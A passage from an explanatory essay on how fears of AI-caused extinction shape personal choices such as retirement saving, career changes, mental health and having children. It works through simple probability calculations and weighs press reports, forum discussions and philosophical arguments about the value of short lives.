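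*s*^(1/*γ*) / (1 + *s*^(1/*γ*)).

| Chance of being alive to spend it | Share to save, *γ* = 1 | Share to save, *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 46% | 48% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% |
| 25% | 20% | 33% |
| 5% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% |

A 50% chance of extinction before retirement should therefore reduce saving by between a sixth and a third, which isn't enough to justify stopping. Soares's decision is easier to understand given his other estimate, which puts the odds of doom above 95% but gives no date. If he expects the disaster before he grows old, then by the same calculation he should save little, especially if he isn't very averse to risk.

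Yampolskiy's argument has the opposite weakness. A 0.1% chance of survival justifies saving some of the money, but at most about 3% of it in this calculation. His behaviour makes more sense if he thinks he has a fair chance of retiring before the catastrophe, as he would if the risk were spread evenly over the century. Saving also requires little sacrifice from him, since he doesn't want to spend the money on luxuries.

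The calculation leaves out tax relief on pension contributions, donations to charity and children who might need the money. Someone who works on AI safety may think a thousand dollars does more good in this year's research budget than in a pension fund. People who agree about the danger differ a lot in these respects.

It also leaves out what happens if the forecast is wrong. A person who had paid in $10,000 a year for the past ten years, at a 7% annual return, would now have about $138,000, and could still spend most of it if they became convinced that the end was near. Someone who had stopped saving would find it hard to catch up if they later became more hopeful.

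### Stories about savings

*The Atlantic* had already reported in 2025 that Soares had stopped saving for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he told the magazine. Tangermann retold this in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, for the technology site Futurism, and wrote that Soares was assuming AI had already guaranteed humanity's end. But Soares told Thompson that he doesn't think extinction is inevitable and does everything he can to prevent it. If he thought it was guaranteed, he would have no reason to spend his career campaigning against it.

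Tangermann also wrote that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expects humanity to be gone by the time he retires. Hendrycks had actually told *The Atlantic* that he expected everything to be fully automated by then, if people were still around.

Elon Musk told people early in 2026, and again in October, not to worry about their pensions, because he expects AI to create so much wealth that saving becomes pointless. Olivia Mitchell, who studies pensions at the Wharton School, objected that greater wealth doesn't guarantee everyone a share of it, as Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports. Her objection is a good reason to keep saving even for someone who accepts Musk's forecast. According to Mint, seven experts on personal finance and AI told Business Insider in January that people should save even if AI transforms the economy.

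Someone who has stopped saving may expect either extinction or abundance. Marantz wrote in the *New Yorker* that some people had given away their savings on the assumption that within a few years money would be useless or everybody would be dead. He didn't name them, so readers can't tell how many there were or which outcome they expected.

Of the six people Business Insider interviewed, only Soares clearly said that he had stopped saving for retirement, but his decision has been widely covered. Fortune ran the headline *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026), and news sites in Britain, Sweden and Turkey reported it too. Someone who saw several of these articles could easily conclude that AI researchers in general have stopped saving.

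### Careers

In the summer of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced that he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he announced that he was setting up the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He also didn't see much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, a reason that would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

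Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, joined the institute's advisory panel although he was less worried than Tsimerman and had long been more anxious about climate change. He joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about the question. He calculates that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average:

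0.001 × 8.2 billion ≈ 8.2 million

If it took a thousand mathematicians to do this, each would account for about 8,000 lives, far more than most people could save in any other job. But nobody knows whether they could reduce the risk that much. If the true effect were a millionth as large, all thousand together would save about eight lives. Tsimerman acknowledges that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do much more for safety, at least in the short term.

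Mike Winer made a similar choice based on a similar calculation. The New York Times profiled him in November 2026, and Antena 3 retold the report in *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*. In 2023 Winer was about to start what he considered his dream job, among the string theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey. In 2024 he left physics for the Alignment Research Center, an eight-employee non-profit founded by Paul Christiano. The group is trying to develop mathematics that would let people look inside an AI model and estimate the probability of a rare disaster that no test would catch.

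Winer puts the chance that the center will help prevent a catastrophe at 1%. He argues that even a 1% chance of saving humanity is probably much more important than anything else a mathematician could do. His argument depends on that figure being roughly right. A person choosing a career has little evidence to tell whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, and someone who already wants to do the work may favour the higher number.

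Winer, too, had more than one reason for leaving physics. He feared extinction, but he was also tormented by the thought that AI would beat him to every discovery. One of his visitors, Reese Pathak, a postdoctoral researcher in statistics at Berkeley, told him that AI systems were solving problems in hours that Pathak had expected to spend years on. Pathak was due to look for a permanent university post, and he wondered what academic life would look like in a few years. Winer replied that this hurts a person's pride, but that he was much more worried about everyone he knew dying.

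Other people have turned down money. Krueger says he has devoted his life to reducing the risk and has passed up huge financial incentives to work for technology companies. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon, who gave up his stock options, claimed that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but admit in private that they are afraid. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger's reply is better evidence than Coxon's report of private conversations, because Hubinger was speaking for himself.

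### Sleep and mental health

Winer had several bad months in 2023 after he began reading about the new chatbots. Dozens of times a day, he heard a voice in his head telling him that AI would take his job or tell better jokes than he could. Eventually he called a mental health counsellor and a childhood friend who worked at the Alignment Research Center. He now eats three meals a day at the office and wakes up thinking about unfinished equations. The work seems to have given him an outlet for his anxiety, although it also keeps him thinking about the danger.

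Yoshua Bengio told the journalist Stephen Witt in 2024 that thoughts of the future kept him awake, and that he was particularly worried about an AI system designing a lethal pathogen to eliminate humanity (Witt, 2025, *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*). Bengio's published p(doom) was far lower than Soares's.

Soares sounds much calmer. He points out that individuals have always lived with the threat of plagues and wars, even if the whole of humanity has rarely faced death at once. Sözcü's *Google mühendisi '10 yıl içinde hepimiz öleceğiz' diyerek kehanetini açıkladı* reports his view that all anyone can do is try their best and live a good life. Soares has worked on the problem for more than ten years, so he has had longer to get used to the idea. He may also feel worse than he sounds in interviews.

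The New York Times also reports that some members of the AI safety movement neglect their health problems because they expect AI either to solve them soon or to make them irrelevant. As with pensions, opposite forecasts can lead to the same behaviour. Neglecting an illness is riskier than neglecting a pension, because a treatable disease can kill someone years before AI could cure it or make it irrelevant. Antena 3's account of the Times report names nobody who has done this and gives no numbers.

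### Having children, or not

Krueger is the clearest named example of someone alarmed about AI who has decided against having children. Both imerazante.gr and Dagens PS report his decision, but they rely on the same Business Insider interview. They present it as one way his fears have shaped his life, without quoting his reasons. He might fear for the child's future, or he might want to spend his time on preventing an AI catastrophe. Someone with only the second reason might still encourage friends to have children.

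Winer still wants a family, although he too thinks people may soon lose control of AI. He has built a dating website, where he jokes that he is looking for "a vintage human wife". He puts the chance of losing control within five years at about 50%, and gives a 22% chance that most people will die as a result. It isn't clear whether the 22% is his overall figure or applies only if control is lost, but either way he thinks it more likely than not that most people would survive losing control.

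Second-hand accounts describe a wider change. The *New York Times* reports that some people in the AI safety movement are delaying having children. Karen Hao, the journalist who wrote the 2025 book *Empire of AI*, claimed in an *Irish Times* interview that many people in the AI industry are forgoing children altogether. Hao did hundreds of interviews for her book, so she may well have heard this from several people. But "many" could mean ten people or a thousand, and the AI industry includes plenty of people who aren't worried about extinction at all. Her claim is worth investigating, but it can't establish how common the decision is.

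In 2023, Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's research laboratory, Google X, advised people who didn't yet have children to wait until the situation became clearer. Speaking on the podcast *Diary of a CEO*, he said he was worried about AI combined with economic, political and environmental threats, and asked whether people who loved their children would want to expose them to such a future. More than three years later, the situation was hardly any clearer. A woman who took his advice at 37 would now be 40 or 41, so for some people waiting means not having children at all.

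Mako's *מסוכן מדי?* (2023) describes strong reactions in Israel to his advice. One reader replied that people had children during great wars and deadly plagues, perhaps because they had no internet where they could listen to experts like him. The columnist already had three daughters and was more concerned with how to prepare them. He wanted them to have good values, communicate well, understand technology and be able to teach themselves. Until recently he had been sure this would be enough, but he no longer knew which courses or skills to encourage. He worried mainly about jobs, which could disappear even if AI did not threaten human survival.

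Julia Wise, a long-standing member of the effective altruism community, wrote about the same uncertainty in her 2024 essay *Raising children on the eve of AI*. She compared modern parents to people in 1750 who were training their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers when factories were on the way. But she noted that many groups in history had wrongly expected the world to end or change completely, and she didn't want to leave her children unprepared for a fairly normal future. Mowshowitz approaches his pension in much the same way, taking the possibility of disaster seriously while still preparing for the possibility that it doesn't come.

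No published survey appears to have measured how many people in the AI risk community have changed their family plans because of AI. The surveys of AI researchers and safety workers that produce the well-known risk estimates record what respondents expect, not how they have changed their lives. Press reports can't show how common such changes are, because journalists look for unusual stories and would rarely cover a researcher who had two children and kept paying into a pension. Business Insider warned that its six interviewees didn't necessarily represent other researchers, according to Mint.

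Even a count of childless researchers wouldn't show how many had decided against children because of AI. Suppose 40% of AI safety researchers in Berkeley said they didn't plan to have children. If 35% of other people of the same age, education and income in the same city said the same, AI could explain at most a small part of the total. A useful survey would need a comparison group like that. It would also need repeated interviews with the same people, because someone who never wanted children may later give AI as the reason.

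Critics quoted in the New York Times report see the Berkeley community as an echo chamber. If one person's decision influences their housemates, a reporter who visits a few houses there could find several people who have put off having children and mistake a local habit for a trend across the field.

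## Is the risk from AI a reason not to have children?

Four different worries about AI can lead people to decide against having children, and they depend on different things. Knowing how many people have made that decision because of AI wouldn't show whether they had good reasons.

| Worry | Does p(doom) matter? | Do timelines matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The child might die young | Yes | Yes, because a catastrophe in 80 years would come too late to cut a childhood short |
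| The child might live in a bad or unrecognisable world | Partly, since AI could end most careers without any catastrophe | Yes |
| The parent would live in fear of losing the child | Less than the parent's temperament | Less than the parent's temperament |
| The parent could spend the time reducing the risk | Only if the parent's work makes a difference | Only if the parent's work makes a difference |

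An anxious person might suffer a lot over a 2% risk, while Nate Soares sounds calm about a risk above 50%. Someone with no plans to work on AI safety can ignore the last worry, regardless of how large the risk is or when it comes.

### A child's chance of growing up

Suppose that the danger of extinction is the same every year and that nothing else kills anyone. If the risk over *T* years is *P*, a child born today reaches 18 with probability

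(1 − *P*)^(18/*T*).

| Risk of extinction | Child's chance of reaching 18 |
|---|---|
| 50% over 10 years | 29% |
| 50% over 30 years | 66% |
| 50% over 100 years | 88% |
| 15% over 10 years | 75% |
| 15% over 30 years | 91% |

The timing of the risk matters as much as its total. A child who faces a 50% risk spread over a century is more likely to grow up than one who faces a 15% risk in the next ten years.

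The first row is close to Soares's estimate. The last is one reading of Adam Gleave's, since he gave no exact number of years. Neither man said the danger would stay constant. According to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, Gleave puts a third of his 15% estimate in the next few years. Zvi Mowshowitz expects much of his 70% to fall in the next two to 20 years, which covers most of the childhood of a baby born now. If the danger in the first row ended after ten years because people had learned to control AI, the child's chance of reaching 18 would be 50% instead of 29%.

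Even if the danger in the first row persisted, the child would on average live through about ten of the 18 years of childhood. Whether that is a reason not to have the child depends on what those years are worth.

### Is a short childhood worth having?

In December 2022, a LessWrong user called Yoreth asked whether AI was coming too soon for people to have children, according to *Should you have children*, a summary of the forum's posts on the subject since 2010. Yoreth had always wanted a family but now found the idea distressing. Yoreth asked whether a parent could look at a child without mourning from the first day, and whether the child's happiness would be real if the joy of childhood depends on hope for the future.

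Most people who answered thought a happy childhood was good in itself. Several remembered hardly thinking about the future as children and enjoying books and games for their own sake. One, who had worked for MIRI for about four years and was expecting a baby, had to fight back offence on behalf of young children.

They are probably right about the pleasures of childhood, but its chores are different, since a child practises long division mainly for use in later years. Julia Wise writes in *Raising children on the eve of AI* that she tries to live a little more as if life might be short, with more hugs and travel, even when travel means missing school. She still sends her children to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. She thinks their lives would be very worthwhile even if they lasted only another five years. Her older children told her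 they were glad to be alive even if humanity doesn't last much longer, though children who are enjoying themselves would be unlikely to say otherwise.

Other readers pointed out that about half of all children once died before the age of 15, and people had families anyway. One objection was that smallpox usually killed some of a couple's children, while an AI catastrophe would kill all of them. Parents of four would lose every child about 6% of the time if each child had a separate 50% chance of dying, but half the time if there were a 50% chance of one event that killed all four. The difference matters to parents who want at least one child to survive them, but each child's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

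Jurkovic, in *Mourning a life without AI*, is gloomier. He thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within 20 years, and he doesn't expect to have children even if humanity survives. In a good future he could raise a simulated family, but he wouldn't want children who felt nothing. If they did have feelings, he thinks it would be wrong to raise them in a simulation of today's world when a much better one existed outside. A reader asked why he couldn't wait for the better world and raise real children there, which his objections to simulations don't address.

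Another commenter thought Jurkovic should say he didn't want a family, rather than that he wouldn't get to have one. This commenter put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 1% and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 5%, which multiply to a risk of at most 0.05% over that period. The two disagreed mostly about AI, though they seemed to be arguing about family life.

A third person objected that nobody chooses to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Someone replied that such a child misses what other children get, whereas in an extinction they would all die together. Extinction would not be unfair in that way, but the child would still lose years of life. A better answer is that hardly anyone is certain of extinction. Even in the first row of the table, the child has more than a one in four chance of growing up.

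One parent replied to the point about mourning from the first day that every child will die eventually, and that nobody grieves for a living daughter unless she is terminally ill. This is a good answer for someone who gives the child a 91% chance of reaching 18, but at 29% the exception for terminal illness begins to apply. Even then, the parents may do better to enjoy the time they have, because grieving early won't give them more of it.

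### Does a good life give anyone a reason to create it?

Philosophers discussed this question long before anyone asked it about AI. Most people think it would be wrong to knowingly have a child whose life would contain almost nothing but suffering. Yet few think a couple wrongs anybody by choosing not to have a child who would be happy. In 1973 the Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan later named the two common beliefs about having children "the Asymmetry".

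It is hard to defend the view that a child's future misery is a reason against having the child but future happiness is not a reason in favour. One defence is that a miserable child would exist and have a complaint, whereas a happy child who is never conceived doesn't exist to complain. But if happiness counts for nothing, even a small chance of misery counts against having any child, and nothing good in the child's life can make up for it. To avoid this conclusion, McMahan considered the idea that the good things in a life might cancel the bad ones without giving anyone a reason to create that life.

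The South African philosopher David Benatar argues in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a harm. He reasons that every life contains some pain, and that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. *Should you have children* describes a 2018 reply in which Jacob Falkovich said he would accept five minutes of the worst pain imaginable for an hour of the greatest pleasure. That is a reason to think pleasure can outweigh pain within a life, but it doesn't prove that starting a life benefits anyone.

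Suppose a child would live happily and then die painlessly at ten. If the good in a life is a reason to create it, there is some reason to have this child, though a weaker one than if the child would live to 80. If the good in a life can only offset the bad, the child's interests don't settle the matter and the parents can follow their own wishes. Benatar would advise against having the child, but he would say the same about one who would live to 80. An early, painless death doesn't decide the question by itself on any of these views.

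If the harm of losing 70 years outweighs ten good years, it is hard to explain why ordinary lives are worth starting, because they could also have been longer. As one LessWrong reader put it, everyone dies young compared with people in a society where they live to 1,000.

Prolonged suffering is different, because almost everyone agrees that it counts against creating a life. Wise says her argument assumes that the worst outcome is death, not dystopia or torture. She admits she hasn't properly thought through that possibility, and advises people who are undecided to think about it more. Published P(doom) figures are little help, since most don't separate quick extinction from a long period of misery. A prospective parent could reasonably worry more about a 2% chance of prolonged misery than a 20% chance of quick extinction.

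AI could also make the world strange without making it bad. In late 2023 Yudkowsky suggested that the last person who would grow up to be employable at intellectual work might already have been born. His remark prompted the discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024*. One participant compared the worry to the possibility of having a child with an intellectual disability, and thought anyone who would love that child was ready for a world with smarter machines. Another didn't expect their daughter ever to have a job, but thought she would have a very satisfying life in more than half of the futures that seemed possible.

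### The parent's fear and the parent's time

One participant in the same discussion called having a child almost a free bet, because the child will have a wonderful life if AI goes well, and the decision won't have mattered if AI kills everyone. Someone objected that the decision would matter a great deal in the meantime, because parents would spend those years afraid for their child as well as themselves.

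*Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes the reaction of Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effect on jobs. She had just taken her children to school when she read that people in the AI industry were warning of extinction, and she stopped abruptly in the street. A writer near Philadelphia, who thought hard about climate change before she had her son, told CNN that AI is now a constant quiet noise at the back of her mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Майките срещу AI*.

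Both women were already mothers, and neither account suggests that their fear made them regret it. Another mother in the LessWrong discussion had assumed that a baby wouldn't be worth having if the world ended within a few years. A month after the birth, she felt it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. Other people find the first years exhausting and expect most of the rewards later. For them, a disaster two years away would be a good reason not to spend that time on pregnancy and sleepless nights.

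*Against anti-natalism*, an essay from the effective altruism community, ranks the parents' happiness first, the child's good life a distant second and the effect on the parents' careers an even more distant third. Short timelines make the effect on careers more important. If caring for a baby took up half of a researcher's working time for three years, the lost time would be 15% of what remained before a deadline ten years away, but less than 4% of a 40-year career.

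Daniel Kokotajlo, who has one child, wrote in reply to Yoreth that he didn't have a second because his timelines had become much shorter. He also thought a second child would seriously interfere with his work on AI risk. Few people are in his position. In 2023, Mowshowitz advised worried readers to have children anyway, and said he might make an exception for very few people. Wise thinks it's fine for parents to put their work first if they want to, but that it would be corrosive for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

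### The comparison with climate change

People were asking whether to have children because of climate change well before they asked about AI. Scott Alexander's *Please Don't Give Up On Having Kids Because Of Climate Change* (2021) cites a poll in which 39% of young people said it made them feel uncertain about having children. In a 2024 survey by the Pew Research Center, 26% of Americans aged 18 to 49 who didn't plan to have children named the environment as a major reason. Only 6% of childless people over 50 did, according to Slashdot's *Is It Ethical to Have Children in the Face of Climate Change?*

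Neither survey measured births, and someone who feels uncertain at 20 may still have three children by 35. People who name the climate as a major reason may also have had other reasons that were enough on their own. One of Alexander's readers called the climate "a neat excuse" for avoiding the responsibilities of parenthood. But according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, other readers had been seriously considering not having children because of the climate, and his article made them reconsider.

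Analysts at Morgan Stanley told investors in 2021 that climate fears were affecting fertility faster than any earlier trend in its decline. Rodriguez and Wiblin, who host a podcast for 80,000 Hours, say that global fertility has declined about 4.5 times as fast since 2016 as it did in the decade before. This faster decline doesn't show that climate fears are the cause. Even the most popular explanation, the cost of children, is doubtful as the main one, because richer people don't have many more children. Nobody knows how many births climate fears have prevented.

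Alexander's main argument against the fear is that scientists expect climate change to do enormous damage without ending civilisation, so a child in a rich country will probably have a fairly normal life. There is no comparable scientific agreement that civilisation will survive AI. He also considers a 1% chance that the scientists are wrong and the planet becomes uninhabitable. He replies that the risk of nuclear war was sometimes well above 1%, and that he is grateful his parents had him anyway. This is a reasonable argument for someone whose p(doom) is 1%, but it doesn't settle the question for someone whose p(doom) is 50%. It also relies on the gratitude of people who were born despite the risk of a nuclear war that never happened.

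The other climate argument is that children add to emissions. Meehan Crist, in the London Review of Books, describes a study which found that having one fewer child saves more than 24 times as much carbon as living without a car. Alexander objects to similar figures because they count the emissions of a child's descendants for generations. The emissions argument has no real equivalent for AI, since having a baby doesn't make AI systems more dangerous, though it might leave a safety researcher with less time for work.

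Alexander also worries that if people who care about the climate stop having children, fewer voters in the next generation will share their concern. This argument, too, applies poorly to AI, because a child born in 2026 can't vote in an American election until 2044, and many in the AI risk community expect the outcome to be settled by then.

Crist argues that pessimism about climate change may be justified but fatalism isn't, because the outcome still depends on what people do. One climate scientist told her to forget about hope, but was herself pregnant with her second child. Crist's argument applies equally well to AI.

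### Would it be better to wait?

People who can't decide could put off having children until the future of AI is clearer. Some LessWrong readers think waiting carries little risk if advanced AI arrives soon, because a friendly superintelligence would probably find ways to help older people have children. One reader replied that the scenario to worry about is the one in which nothing happens. A couple who waited might then be too old to conceive and have no new medicine to help them.

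In 2004, the French demographer Henri Leridon estimated women's chances of having a child without fertility treatment. About 91% of women who start trying at 30 conceive within four years and go on to give birth, compared with 84% of those who start at 35 and 64% of those who start at 40. Freezing eggs can offset some of the decline from waiting, but it doesn't guarantee a baby.

The benefit of waiting depends on how the risk changes over time. If the risk were the same every year, waiting would not help the child, because a baby born five years from now would have the same 29% chance of reaching 18 as one born today. Waiting helps if the danger will soon pass, or if a few more years will show whether researchers can control advanced AI. On Mowshowitz's forecast, a woman of 35 might have to wait until she was 55 for most of the danger to be over. A woman of 25 could wait five years for better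 evidence and lose little.
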